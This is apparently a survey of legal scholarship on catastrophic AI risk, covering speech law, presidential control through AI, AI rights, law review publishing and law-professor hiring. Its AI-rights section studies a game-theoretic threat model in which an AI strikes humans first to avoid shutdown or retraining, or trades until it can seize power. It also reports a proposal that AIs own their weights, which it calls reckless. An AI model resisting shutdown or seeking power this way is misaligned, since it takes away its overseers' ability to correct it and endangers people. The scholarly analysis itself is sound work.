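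Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The answer may matter less for laws against the worst dangers, since preventing a pandemic is about as compelling a reason as a government can have. Milder laws could be more vulnerable to challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content. AI companies could cite that decision to challenge a duty to publish their safety policies, which is one of the measures radical optionality relies on.

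### A president with AI officials

Another constitutional worry is that AI could make the government itself too powerful. According to the unitary executive theory, the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. In practice, no president can supervise about two million civilian employees, who interpret instructions in their own way, work slowly, or object. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein argues that AI could make this control possible in practice, because a system trained to apply the president's preferences could review or make decisions across every agency.

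The law-following agents described earlier would refuse illegal orders, but many of the orders that worry Rozenshtein might be legal. An immigration agency, for instance, has some freedom to decide which cases to pursue. If one AI system made all those choices as the president wished, every decision could be legal, but the independent judgment of thousands of officials would disappear.

Supporters of the unitary executive would welcome part of this. Voters elect the president but not the officials who serve below, so tighter presidential control could make government more accountable. That argument is weaker when the public can't see what preferences the AI system has learned, and when Congress expected human officials to apply its statutes.

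The subject became urgent in 2026 because of a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. The department had designated the company a supply chain risk, and on 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that much of the resulting debate was about what the government may use AI for, such as lethal autonomous weapons. The phrase "advice and consent" comes from the Senate's power to approve treaties and senior appointments. Applying it to AI would give legislators a say before a major system came into use. The dispute led Winter and Bullock to leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. Such powers could be useful in a real catastrophe, but a government could also use them to punish a company it disliked.

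### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system can feel anything.

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. "Attack" means permanently disabling the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down. They consider an AI system that can plan, has different goals from people, and might win a conflict with them but could also lose. Its owner would like to shut it down or retrain it, and the law supports the owner. The system therefore has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to shut it down sooner.

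| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

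Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down, though this objection doesn't apply to an agent that obeys the law by design. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it raises what AIs get from obeying humans who exploit them to 1,500 and leaves the humans with 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting back, and humans still get more from exploiting them than from leaving them alone. But the scheme fails if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, which adds up to more than 3,999.

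Trade can do better because it creates new value for both sides to share. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they could not enforce a promise not to start a war, because they might not survive the war. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

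The payoffs don't guarantee peace, however. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking (1,000) than by trading (0), so war remains a stable outcome. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side. A player choosing between trade and an immediate attack should trade only if the chance that the other side attacks is below:

**(V − 5,000) ÷ (V − 4,000)**

If trade is worth 5,100, a 10 per cent chance of attack is enough to make striking first the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, peace remains the better choice until the chance of attack exceeds 83 per cent. Trade therefore helps keep the peace most when both sides expect it to be extremely valuable.

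Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing a gain less the later it comes, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. That is true only if the discount rate is low. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is short of 5,000. The highest workable rate is 0.06 per cent per exchange. With one exchange a day, that allows a discount rate of about 20 per cent a year, which is ample, but with one a month it allows only 0.7 per cent.

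The prize for attacking also stays at 5,000 in the model, however rich the two sides become. In reality there would be more to seize, and an AI system could trade peacefully until it had bought enough computing power to win. Salib and Goldstein discuss the danger that rights would strengthen AIs, but they argue that where the rights make any difference, the expected effect is good.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. AI systems might hire people for the same reason, even if they were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein admit that this depends on what the AIs are short of. If they were short of computer chips, they could gain by hiring people, who don't need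 chips to live. But if they were short of energy, which people do need, they would have a reason to take it and let people starve. Even if AIs did hire people, the wages might not be enough to live on.

The starting payoffs can also be disputed. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets out a game in which an AI system that gains more from peace than from fighting will cooperate if humans trust it, even without new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

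They also cite evidence from human history. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and one review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But human traders can't copy themselves, and they rarely expect to become vastly more powerful than their customers. The model explains well why threats may fail, but it provides much weaker support for the claim that contracts would prevent conflict.

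*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should have inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. Granting this before anyone can check a system's goals would be reckless, because it would remove the option of shutting down a dangerous system.

### When AI systems use and make law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI rights could backfire. Corporations used their legal status to gain power and then influenced the laws that govern them, sometimes against the public interest, and AI systems could do the same. They might not need formal rights to start doing this, because Kolt expects them to take on several legal roles as they become more capable.

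He imagines a startup whose founder uses AI agents instead of employees. One agent collects data from websites and may break their terms of service, so the law is relevant to its actions even if it has no legal duties. Another negotiates a patent licence, using the law as a business would. AI systems also help make law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI.

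If the same few models draft statutes and decide cases, one model's mistakes could spread through a whole legal system. An AI system could also write lenient rules for itself. Kolt points out that Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to Claude's constitution. AI officials might change rules faster than people could learn them. They might also detect every minor offence, which would leave little room for civil disobedience.

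Kolt suggests using AI systems to check whether other AI systems obey the law, and requiring companies to include legal compliance in the documents that shape their models. Neither would be enough if AI systems wrote the law that the models were supposed to follow. He wants researchers to work on what he calls legal disempowerment, in which people gradually lose the ability to understand or influence their own legal system. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, similarly asks whether human law could survive superintelligence. An AI-drafted ordinance about water meters falls far short of these scenarios, and human legislators still had to pass it. Kolt's concern is most convincing where officials approve AI drafts without having time to read them.

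### Skills and branches of law

These lines of work call for quite different training.

| Line of work | Branches of law | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation before harm | Administrative, environmental and international law | Risk analysis and a good understanding of safety tests |
| Radical optionality | Administrative and employment law, and the division of power between states and the federal government | Drafting statutes and knowing how agencies work |
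| Openness | Intellectual property, antitrust and export controls | Detailed knowledge of how companies build AI systems |
| Speech | First Amendment law | Close reading of precedent and some philosophy of language |
| Presidential power | Constitutional, administrative and national security law | Knowledge of how officials make decisions |
| Rights for AI systems | Contract, property, tort and corporate law | Game theory and economics |
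| Superintelligence and law | Legal philosophy and constitutional law | Computer science |

Few people have all the skills needed for even one of the more technical lines of research, so scholars often collaborate. Salib wrote about AI rights with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, while Kolt holds a post in both law and computer science. A conventionally trained lawyer could most easily start with speech or presidential power, where most of the evidence is in cases and statutes.

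## Where is this work published, and how is it selected?

Most of the field's main articles appear in American law reviews, where law students decide what to publish. People in other disciplines find this strange. When Peter Salib described the system in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the host, whose background is in machine learning, asked what happens if the students choose badly.

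### How a law review chooses an article

American authors send the same article to many law reviews at once, often through Scholastica, a platform that 747 law reviews use. Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026) shows two busy seasons, starting around 1 February and 1 August. About a third of 2025 submissions arrived in the six weeks after 1 February, and about a fifth in the six weeks after 1 August. Acceptances took 19 days on average, and rejections took 47.

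Suppose a professor submits an article to 40 law reviews on 3 February. On 22 February a low-ranked review offers to publish it and gives her a week to answer. She asks the higher-ranked reviews to decide before her deadline, which lawyers call expediting. One of them makes an offer, and she uses it to expedite again with even higher-ranked reviews. When the better offers stop coming, she accepts the best one and withdraws the article everywhere else.

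Reviews have tried to control this race in different ways. According to Stanford Law Review's *Article Submissions*, it and several peers promised in 2011 to give authors at least seven days to consider any offer. NYU Law Review's *For Authors* instead gives authors one hour to accept an offer that follows an expedite request, which leaves them almost no time to use it elsewhere. Yale Law Journal's *Volume 136 Submission Guidelines* let authors submit only to the journal, because some authors had felt pressure to accept other offers while its editors were still reading.

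About one in 14 decisions on Scholastica in 2025 was an acceptance, but that rate understates an article's chance of being published, since most of the rejected articles were also under review elsewhere. Fagan estimates in *The Coming Law Review Shortage* that authors write about 5,000 articles a year for roughly 5,600 places, so nearly every competent article can appear somewhere, and authors compete over where. He estimates that the main reviews at the 14 highest-ranked law schools have only about 280 places a year in total. The George Washington Law Review told him in April 2025 that it had received more than 2,500 submissions for eight places.

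### What student editors favour

Fagan, a law professor in Houston, describes second-year students who screen thousands of manuscripts, sometimes decide in hours, and use the author's prestige and the topic's trendiness as signs of quality. The evidence is better for prestige than for topic. A 2008 survey by Jason Nance and Dylan Steinberg drew 191 responses from editors at 163 journals. Editors reported that they looked for well-known authors largely because a famous name would raise the journal's standing, and they didn't necessarily assume that famous authors wrote better articles.

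Albert Yoon's 2013 study, which Fagan cites, used publication records for more than 25,000 articles in nearly 200 general law reviews instead of editors' own accounts. On average, a review published more articles by professors at its own school than by professors at any other, and later authors cited those articles less often than articles by outsiders. This suggests that editors lower their standards for their own professors. It is weaker evidence that they favour famous schools in general.

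Both studies are old, and some leading reviews now hide the author's identity. At Stanford, for example, the editors who vote on an article don't know who wrote it or where the author works. This should reduce the effect of prestige, although editors could still identify most authors from drafts posted online under their names.

On trendy topics, Fagan relies on a 1998 essay by the legal historian Lawrence Friedman, which gives an experienced scholar's impression but no count. Editors' stated preferences on length are clearer. Stanford Law Review has set a limit of 30,000 words and said it prefers about 20,000. The median article on Scholastica in 2025 had 21,656 words, so authors seem to know what editors want.

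### Student editors and expert reviewers

Law journals in Britain and the rest of Europe mostly use peer review. An author submits to one journal at a time, and academic editors send the article to specialists, usually without the author's name. The process can take many months, and after a rejection, the author has to start again at another journal.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Salib's host explained that graduate students write many of the reviews and that senior researchers can overrule them. The conference date sets a deadline for everyone. Papers run to about eight or 12 pages, whereas Salib and Goldstein's article on AI rights has 88. A lawyer would usually have to write a new paper for such a conference rather than shorten an existing one.

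Richard Posner, who published a book on catastrophe in 2004, was also a prominent critic of student editing. He thought it had made sense when professors wrote mainly for practising lawyers, and that it survived through inertia after they began writing for other scholars. Some journals have tried to add expert review, including the Northwestern University Law Review, which set up a peer review board. Fagan finds that such experiments rarely last, because professors are short of time and students want to keep control.

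Salib weakly favours selection by student editors. He has never published in a peer-reviewed journal, but Goldstein, a philosopher, has told him that peer review pushes authors towards narrow questions that interest a few likely reviewers, and that those reviewers can block unfashionable ideas. Law reviews have far more people available to read an article. Salib believes that all of the Harvard Law Review's roughly 60 editors discuss an article and vote on it.

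Selection by students has probably helped research on catastrophic AI risk. When Salib presented an earlier paper to law faculties, he spent most of his time trying to persuade them that AI systems might soon have goals and plan how to achieve them. Under peer review, professors like these would probably have refereed his next article. He expected a random law review to publish it, if any did, and was pleasantly surprised when Virginia's student editors accepted it.

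But students are less able to catch technical weaknesses. Discounting can undo the result of Salib and Goldstein's model, and a referee who worked on game theory might have insisted that they include it. Salib calls their article "a little weird" for a law review because it contains game theory tables.

Law professors partly make up for the lack of referees by presenting drafts to one another. Kolt thanks ten scholars for comments on "Governing AI Agents", along with audiences at the RAND Corporation, Georgetown, Harvard, a forum for junior scholars and an Alabama roundtable on AI safety law. That is more expert criticism than most refereed articles get. But an author chooses which comments to act on, and the people commenting cannot reject the article.

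### Where the main articles appeared

The table below lists 16 of the field's main works, including five not yet mentioned in this report. Matthew Scherer's article was an early attempt by a lawyer to address loss of control over AI systems. Chinmayi Sharma proposes that governments license AI engineers and hold them to malpractice standards, as they do doctors. Jonas Schuett and four co-authors ask when regulators of frontier AI should use broad principles and when detailed rules. Matthijs Maas's book is about international governance. Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how the law should tell one AI agent from another, which a court would need to do before it could hold an agent to any obligation.

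| Authors | Work | Year | Where it appeared | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" | 2016 | Harvard Journal of Law & Technology | Specialist technology journal, student-edited |
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" | 2019 (draft 2018) | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | Peer-reviewed conference |
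| Kolt | "Algorithmic Black Swans" | 2024 | Washington University Law Review | General law review |
| Arbel, Tokson and Lin | "Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" | 2024 | Arizona State Law Journal | General law review |
| Salib | "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" | 2024 | Washington University Law Review | General law review |
| Arbel, Copus and colleagues | "Open Questions in Law and AI Safety" | 2024 | Lawfare | Online magazine |
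| Sharma | "AI's Hippocratic Oath" | 2025 | Washington University Law Review | General law review |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | "Law-Following AI" | 2025 | Fordham Law Review | General law review |
| Schuett and colleagues | "From Principles to Rules" | 2025 | An Oxford Handbook on generative AI | Book chapter |
| Maas | *Architectures of Global AI Governance* | 2025 | Oxford University Press | Book |
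| Kolt | "Governing AI Agents" | 2026 | Notre Dame Law Review | General law review |
| Salib and Goldstein | "AI Rights for Human Safety" | 2026 | Virginia Law Review | General law review |
| Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma | "Unbundling AI Openness" | 2026 | Wisconsin Law Review | General law review |
| Arbel, Goldstein and Salib | "How to Count AIs" | 2026 | LawAI's website | Institute research article |
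| Kolt | "Superintelligence and Law" | 2026 | LawAI's website | Institute research article |
| Weil | "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" | 2027 (forthcoming) | Oregon Law Review | General law review |

Weil's tort article has not yet come out in a law review. He posted it in January 2024 as "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence". Its new title mentions strict liability and punitive damages instead of catastrophic risk, which may help it reach tort scholars who have no interest in catastrophe.

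Nine of the 16 works are in general law reviews, which publish on every legal subject. The list is a selection, so the proportion is only a rough guide, but it fits the authors' incentives. General reviews usually carry more prestige than specialist ones at the same school, which matters in hiring and promotion. The authors also write about tort, property or the Constitution, and want to reach people who work on those subjects. The Washington University Law Review published three of the nine. Among these general reviews, only Virginia's belongs to one of the 14 law schools that traditionally rank highest.

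American law reviews also publish authors who work abroad, such as Kolt in Jerusalem and Goldstein in Hong Kong. The students who run these reviews don't require authors to have a job at an American law school.

Specialist technology journals seem less important to this field than an outsider might expect, though they do publish on neighbouring topics. UC Law San Francisco's *Recent AI, Technology, and Innovation Scholarship and Engagement* (2025) lists an article by Zac Henderson on AI agents as forthcoming in Harvard's technology journal. Peer-reviewed law journals are a better fit for research on European regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI harms that cross borders, cites a 2025 article on general-purpose models and systemic risk in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*.

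### The Cambridge Commentary

European lawyers also rely on commentaries, reference works that explain a statute provision by provision. In April 2026, LawAI and a University of Cambridge programme launched the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, with Christoph Winter as general editor. LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes it as the first scholarly commentary to deal only with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The editors started online with commentary on Chapter V of the Act, which contains the core of those rules, and are adding other parts as they finish them.

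The Cambridge Commentary sets out where a provision is ambiguous and gives the best arguments for each reading, whereas a law review article normally defends one thesis. Contributors say so when they prefer one reading. A company lawyer who needs to know whether a retrained model counts as a new model will probably find the Commentary more useful than an 88-page argument for changing the law. The work is also timely, because the EU has been able to enforce these rules since the second half of 2026.

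The Cambridge Commentary has competitors, including a 728-page book on the whole AI Act that Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026) published in May. It covers banned practices, high-risk systems and the Act's links with data protection law. A printed book is easier to cite but harder to update, which matters because the EU amended the Act two months later. LawAI helps to run the Cambridge Commentary and LawAI's director edits it, so inclusion is a weaker sign of outside approval than acceptance by an independent journal.

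### Speed, prestige and readers

American law reviews generally let authors post drafts before publication, so authors rarely have to choose between a fast outlet and a prestigious one. Most legal scholars use SSRN, an online archive for law and the social sciences. Some also use arXiv, which computer scientists read. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), for example, is on arXiv, although its long legal footnotes make it look like a law review article. Neither archive checks the quality of a paper's argument. The University of Alabama's law school has a working paper series on AI safety law, which included "Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence".

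The delay between draft and publication varies a lot:

| Article | First public draft | Law review publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Law-Following AI" | May 2025 | 2025 | Less than eight months |
| "Governing AI Agents" | April 2024 | 2026 | About two years |
| "AI Rights for Human Safety" | August 2024 | 2026 | About two years |
| Weil's tort article | January 2024 | 2027 (expected) | About three years or more |

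Scholars often respond to a paper while it is still a draft. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent work, called "Governing AI Agents" a "must-read conversation starter" based on the SSRN version. Ramakrishnan's criticism of Weil also responds to a manuscript.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" shows what each outlet adds. A month after posting the draft, Salib and Goldstein (2024) published a short version of the argument on Lawfare, titled *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*. That autumn Salib presented the article at Fordham's law school, where the professors went straight to questions such as whether the payoffs were right. By June 2025 the Virginia Law Review had accepted it, and Salib was discussing it for more than three hours on a podcast with an audience of software engineers and AI researchers. The printed version came out about a year later. It cites an AI model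 released in February 2026 and web pages checked that April, so the authors could at least update their evidence while they waited.

The printed article probably mattered least for readership. Salib told AXRP that, to a first approximation, "no one reads law review articles, not even law professors". He compares them to popular nonfiction books, where people know the main argument and look up the chapter they doubt. On that view, the long version lets a sceptic check the reasoning, while Lawfare and podcasts bring in the readers. Virginia's acceptance also gave the authors a sign, unavailable from the fast outlets, that people outside the field took the idea seriously.

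The best plan for a similar article is therefore to post a draft, write a short version immediately, and submit the long one in February. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors did much the same with "Law-Following AI". O'Keefe announced the working paper in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, on 13 May 2025, and two days later he could link to a Lawfare podcast and summary. An author who only wants to influence a bill due for a vote in two months could skip the law review.

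When work is published quickly, other people may repeat an argument before anyone has checked it carefully, and they may never see corrections made in the final version. Lawfare has editors who select and improve what it publishes, but Salib is one of them, so the field's frequent appearances there are not fully independent evidence of wider interest.

### Articles written with AI

Law reviews now also have to deal with articles that AI has partly written. Julian Nyarko, a professor at Stanford Law School, ran articles from top law reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI produced. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) quotes his results:

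| | 2025 | 2026 (to about September) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles checked | 273 | 165 |
| Articles with any sign of AI text | 9 (3.3%) | 25 (15.2%) |
| Articles with more than 5% AI text | 5 (1.8%) | 9 (5.5%) |
| AI's share of all words | 0.20% | 1.10% |

Pangram classified nearly 65 per cent of one article as AI text. In four of the 25 articles, it found AI text only in the abstract or summary. Footnotes contained little AI text, which surprised Nyarko because writing them is tedious. Brian Leiter, the law professor and philosopher who runs the blog, thought whoever wrote the mostly AI-written article should lose their job, tenured or not. He called professors who used AI for abstracts lazy but would not fire them.

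Detectors make mistakes, and authors can disguise AI text to evade them. *Dear Law Review editors*, an open letter on the legal news site Above the Law, warns that false accusations could ruin careers. But false alarms can't explain the rise. Even if every article that Pangram flagged in 2025 was entirely human-written, the same error rate would produce only five or six false alarms in 2026, and Pangram flagged 25. AI text is probably even more common in new submissions, since authors wrote many of the 2026 articles at least a year before publication, and the sample includes only articles that top reviews accepted.

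Fagan expects AI to increase the number of articles as well. He forecasts that the most productive professors will go from two articles a year to three, and middling ones from one every two years to one a year. Total output would rise from about 5,000 articles to about 8,000, while the number of places would stay near 5,600. He puts the shortage at roughly 3,000 places, but subtracting 5,600 from 8,000 gives about 2,400. He acknowledges that all of these numbers are rough guesses. He also disclosed that he used ChatGPT to edit the essay and format its citations.

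Law reviews had not seen a surge in submissions by the end of 2025. Scholastica's acceptance rate fell only from one decision in 12 to one in 14, which could reflect slightly more submissions or slightly pickier editors. Submissions to academic journals in general have grown faster. *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that submissions on one platform grew by 17 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in 2026, with the fastest growth at the smallest and least selective journals. Nobody appears to have counted how many law review submissions are about AI, so it is unclear how crowded the subject has become. A new author should still assume that editors see many more articles on AI than they did in 2023, and that the topic alone no longer makes a manuscript stand out.

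If Fagan is right, overworked editors will rely even more on an author's reputation, which would hurt newcomers and professors at lower-ranked schools. He also expects more symposia, because a law review can leave much of the selection to the professor organising the symposium. Symposia could suit a small field with a few committed organisers, such as the scholars who sought money for an AI safety symposium in 2023.

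Most journals with published rules allow AI but require authors to disclose it:

- **Stanford Law Review:** Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) requires authors to disclose any use that significantly affected an article's substance, originality or reliability. They needn't mention minor copy-editing or help with finding sources.
- **California Law Review:** under California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026), every author whose article the review accepts must sign an agreement on AI use and disclosure. The review adopted the rule on 28 January 2026.
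- **Harvard's technology journal:** Harvard JOLT allows AI at any stage of writing if the author describes its use in a footnote on the title page.
- **Yale's technology journal:** Yale Journal of Law and Technology's *For Authors* requires a statement even from authors who did not use AI.
- **Toronto's student law review:** University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review's *Generative AI Use Policy* lets editors run a suspicious article through a detector and reject it if the author hid the use of AI.

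Vanderbilt's law review already had an AI policy in June 2024, but the Stanford and California rules date from January 2026, just before the spring submission season. The Texas A&M Journal of Property Law has gone much further, publishing a volume of articles that authors had drafted with AI as a guide for other journals, according to Above the Law's *Law Review Puts Out Full Issue Of Articles Written With AI*.

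Disclosure rules depend on authors' honesty, but authors who admit using AI may hurt their chances of publication. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, which examines the policies of ten publishers, conferences and other bodies, describes an experiment by Li and others in which manuscripts got lower average ratings when authors disclosed help from AI. The effect was strongest when AI had generated content and weaker when it had only made small edits. None of this involved law reviews, but student editors with thousands of manuscripts to reject could easily react the same way. California's rule partly avoids the problem by asking for the signed agreement only after acceptance, whereas Stanford asks at submission.

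## How does someone get hired as a law professor in this field?

Law schools judge candidates largely by their articles, so future professors need time to write before they are hired. Candidates who want to study catastrophic AI risk go through the same process as candidates in tax or contracts, though two new fellowships exist for people with that interest.

### From law degree to fellowship

The usual American route starts with a Juris Doctor (JD), a three-year law degree taken after a first degree in any subject. Many future professors then spend a year or two as law clerks, helping judges research cases and draft opinions. Some practise law for a few years. A growing number also earn a doctorate, often in a subject such as economics or history. Most then take a temporary post as a fellow or visiting assistant professor (VAP).

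*So You Want to Be an Environmental Law Professor* shows how common these steps are. It uses law professor Sarah Lawsky's data on 1,132 people whom American law schools hired for tenure-track posts between 2011 and 2022. Sixty-two of them specialised in environmental, energy or natural resources law. They make a useful comparison for AI risk, another small specialty that depends on technical knowledge.

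| | New professors in general | New environmental law professors |
|---|---|---|
| Law degree from one of 14 leading schools | 75% | 60% |
| Fellowship or VAP post | 73–84%, depending on the year | 81% |
| Clerkship | 57% | 44% |
| Any further degree | 58% | 79% |
| Doctorate (hired 2011–2016) | 24% | 18% |
| Doctorate (hired 2017–2022) | 46% | 50% |

In the rows for law schools, clerkships and further degrees, the general column leaves out the environmental lawyers.

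A fellowship is now almost a requirement, and a doctorate may be becoming one. But the table covers only people who got jobs. Many unsuccessful candidates also had fellowships, so the 81 per cent figure is not a fellow's chance of getting a post. The table also leaves out publications, which were probably the most important factor but proved too hard to measure.

The environmental lawyers took an average of nine years to get from their law degree to a tenure-track post. The most common gap was five years, and the range was two to 24. A student who graduates in 2027, clerks for a year, practises for two, and starts a two-year fellowship in summer 2030 would apply for jobs in autumn 2031 and start teaching in 2032, five years after graduating. A doctorate could easily add another four or five years.

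The two-year fellowship gives her only about a year to write before she applies. For a law review to accept her article in the spring season before she applies, she has to submit it in February 2031, roughly six months after she arrives. A fellow who starts without a draft is already behind, and catching up is especially hard if she also has to learn how AI systems work.

### Applications, job talks and offers

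The hiring season begins in August. Candidates have traditionally filed a form with a central register run by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS), and many also write directly to schools. The AALS also runs a workshop for candidates. At the one on 6 August 2026, they heard from professors and administrators with hiring experience and discussed interview questions, according to University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky delivers talk on law school hiring at AALS Candidates Workshop*.

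A committee of professors chooses whom to interview, often for about half an hour by video. It then invites a few people to spend a day at the school. The most important part of the day is the job talk, in which the candidate presents an article to the faculty and answers questions. The professors then vote, and the dean negotiates the offer.

A candidate who gives a job talk on catastrophic AI risk may have to spend most of the hour persuading the faculty that AI systems might soon have goals, as Peter Salib did with an earlier paper. That leaves little time to show legal skill. An article on negligence or the limits of presidential power that uses advanced AI as its main example is probably a safer choice than one whose argument works only if the audience accepts the forecast.

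Offers differ less than an outsider might expect. Adam Chilton, who spent three years helping the University of Chicago's law fellows find posts, recalls in *Do You Really Want to be a Law Professor?* that the best offers had perhaps twice the pay of the worst, or half the teaching. He also warns that professors have less choice than other lawyers about where they live. But he points out that a law degree from a good school leads to many other careers, so the degree is not wasted on someone who fails to get a professorship, as many doctorates might be.

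### How many jobs there are

TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026) counts 105 tenure-track hires at 75 American law schools for 2025–26, based on reports Lawsky had received by 31 May 2026. At least 45 of those schools must have hired only one person, which helps explain why candidates have little choice of location. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report* gives a total of 108.

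| Hiring years | Average number of reported hires a year |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 76 |
| 2022–2025 | 122 |
| 2026 | 105 |

The latest season was about 14 per cent below the recent average but well above the years before it. Hiring has been both much higher and much lower than this, with reported hires peaking at 167 in 2008 and later falling to 62, according to ABA Journal's *Fewer entry-level law profs hired for tenure-track jobs this year*. All of these figures count only hires reported to Lawsky, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

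Six law schools (Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, NYU and Columbia) produce as many as half of the new professors in many years. According to Leiter Reports' *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026), a candidate's chances vary a lot even among these six. More than 80 per cent of Chicago's candidates found posts this year, whereas in most years no more than a quarter of NYU's do. NYU sends many more people to the market, so it can still produce many new professors despite its lower success rate.

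Schools outside the leading group produce far fewer law professors. UC Law SF ranks 18th nationally, with 11 graduates who became tenure-track professors between 2011 and 2025. New professors also rarely start at a school that ranks above their own. Among the environmental lawyers, only three of the 54 who could be compared did so. Graduates of schools outside the leading 14 do get jobs, though. For example, the person who compiled those figures has a law degree and a genetics doctorate from the University of Arizona, and got a post at Florida International University after a VAP position in New York.

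Hiring of professors from other law schools fell more sharply than entry-level hiring. In late April 2026, Brian Leiter's list of professors changing schools had about 30 names, compared with more than 100 the year before. TaxProf Blog's *Decrease in Lateral Hiring at Law Schools* (2026) quotes his guess that the Trump administration's conflict with universities had made their funding uncertain and left less money for hiring. By June, after late additions, his list had reached about half of the previous year's total.

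A reader replied to Leiter's blog post *The collapse of the lateral market in law schools during 2025-26* (2026) that one year's change means little without a longer average. That seems right, because the post counted only about 50 entry-level hires, and that number doubled within about a month as more reports arrived. Still, a fall of half in lateral hiring is large, and it matters to anyone who plans to start at a lower-ranked school, publish well on AI, and then move.

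Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 105 new professors work on AI, let alone on catastrophic risk. Lawsky's spreadsheets have listed specialties in the past, so someone could make a rough count, but "AI" would cover many unrelated interests. For example, Morgan Gray joined the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota in 2026 as an expert in AI. The law school's *St. Thomas Lawyer Summer 2026* lists Gray's subjects as language processing, machine learning and computer models of legal argument, which have little to do with preventing disasters.

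Environmental law, another small specialty, accounted for about 5 per cent of hires, usually three or four people a year, even though most law schools teach several courses in it. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable set of courses. Even if it reached 1 per cent of hires, that would be one new professor a year.

Schools also hire partly to fill gaps in their teaching. Jessica Erickson, a corporate law professor with long experience on a hiring committee, describes the market as many small markets for different subjects. There are markets for candidates who can teach torts or administrative law, but there may be none for someone who can teach only AI safety law.

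### Fellowships for people interested in AI risk

LawAI created its Law & AI Academic Fellowship in 2026 as an alternative to a law school's visiting assistant professor (VAP) post. Fellows get $130,000 a year for two years and spend most of their time writing articles for law journals. LawAI may add a third year for a fellow who has done well and needs more time to find a post, if the money is available.

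Each fellow gets an academic mentor, practice interviews, and at least $5,000 a year to travel to conferences and job talks, plus another $5,000 for professional development. Fellows can hire LawAI's seasonal fellows as research assistants and can live where they like for most of the year, but they must spend at least a month working with staff in Washington or Cambridge. In *Academic Fellowship*, LawAI lists suitable topics ranging from biosecurity to tax and promises fellows control over their own conclusions.

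LawAI presents the absence of required teaching as an advantage, which it clearly is for someone with only a year to write. But law schools are also hiring a teacher, and a fellow outside a law school has no professors nearby who might read drafts, sit through a practice job talk and recommend the fellow to friends elsewhere. LawAI seems aware of this and sensibly encourages fellows to arrange some teaching and spend time at a university. It offers to help with both, though it can't guarantee a place.

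The entry standard for LawAI's fellowship is close to that of law schools. LawAI wants strong grades plus some combination of a clerkship, legal practice, journal editing, publications, a research agenda or another degree. The fellowship therefore gives more time to people who are already plausible candidates and will do less for someone whose record would put off a hiring committee.

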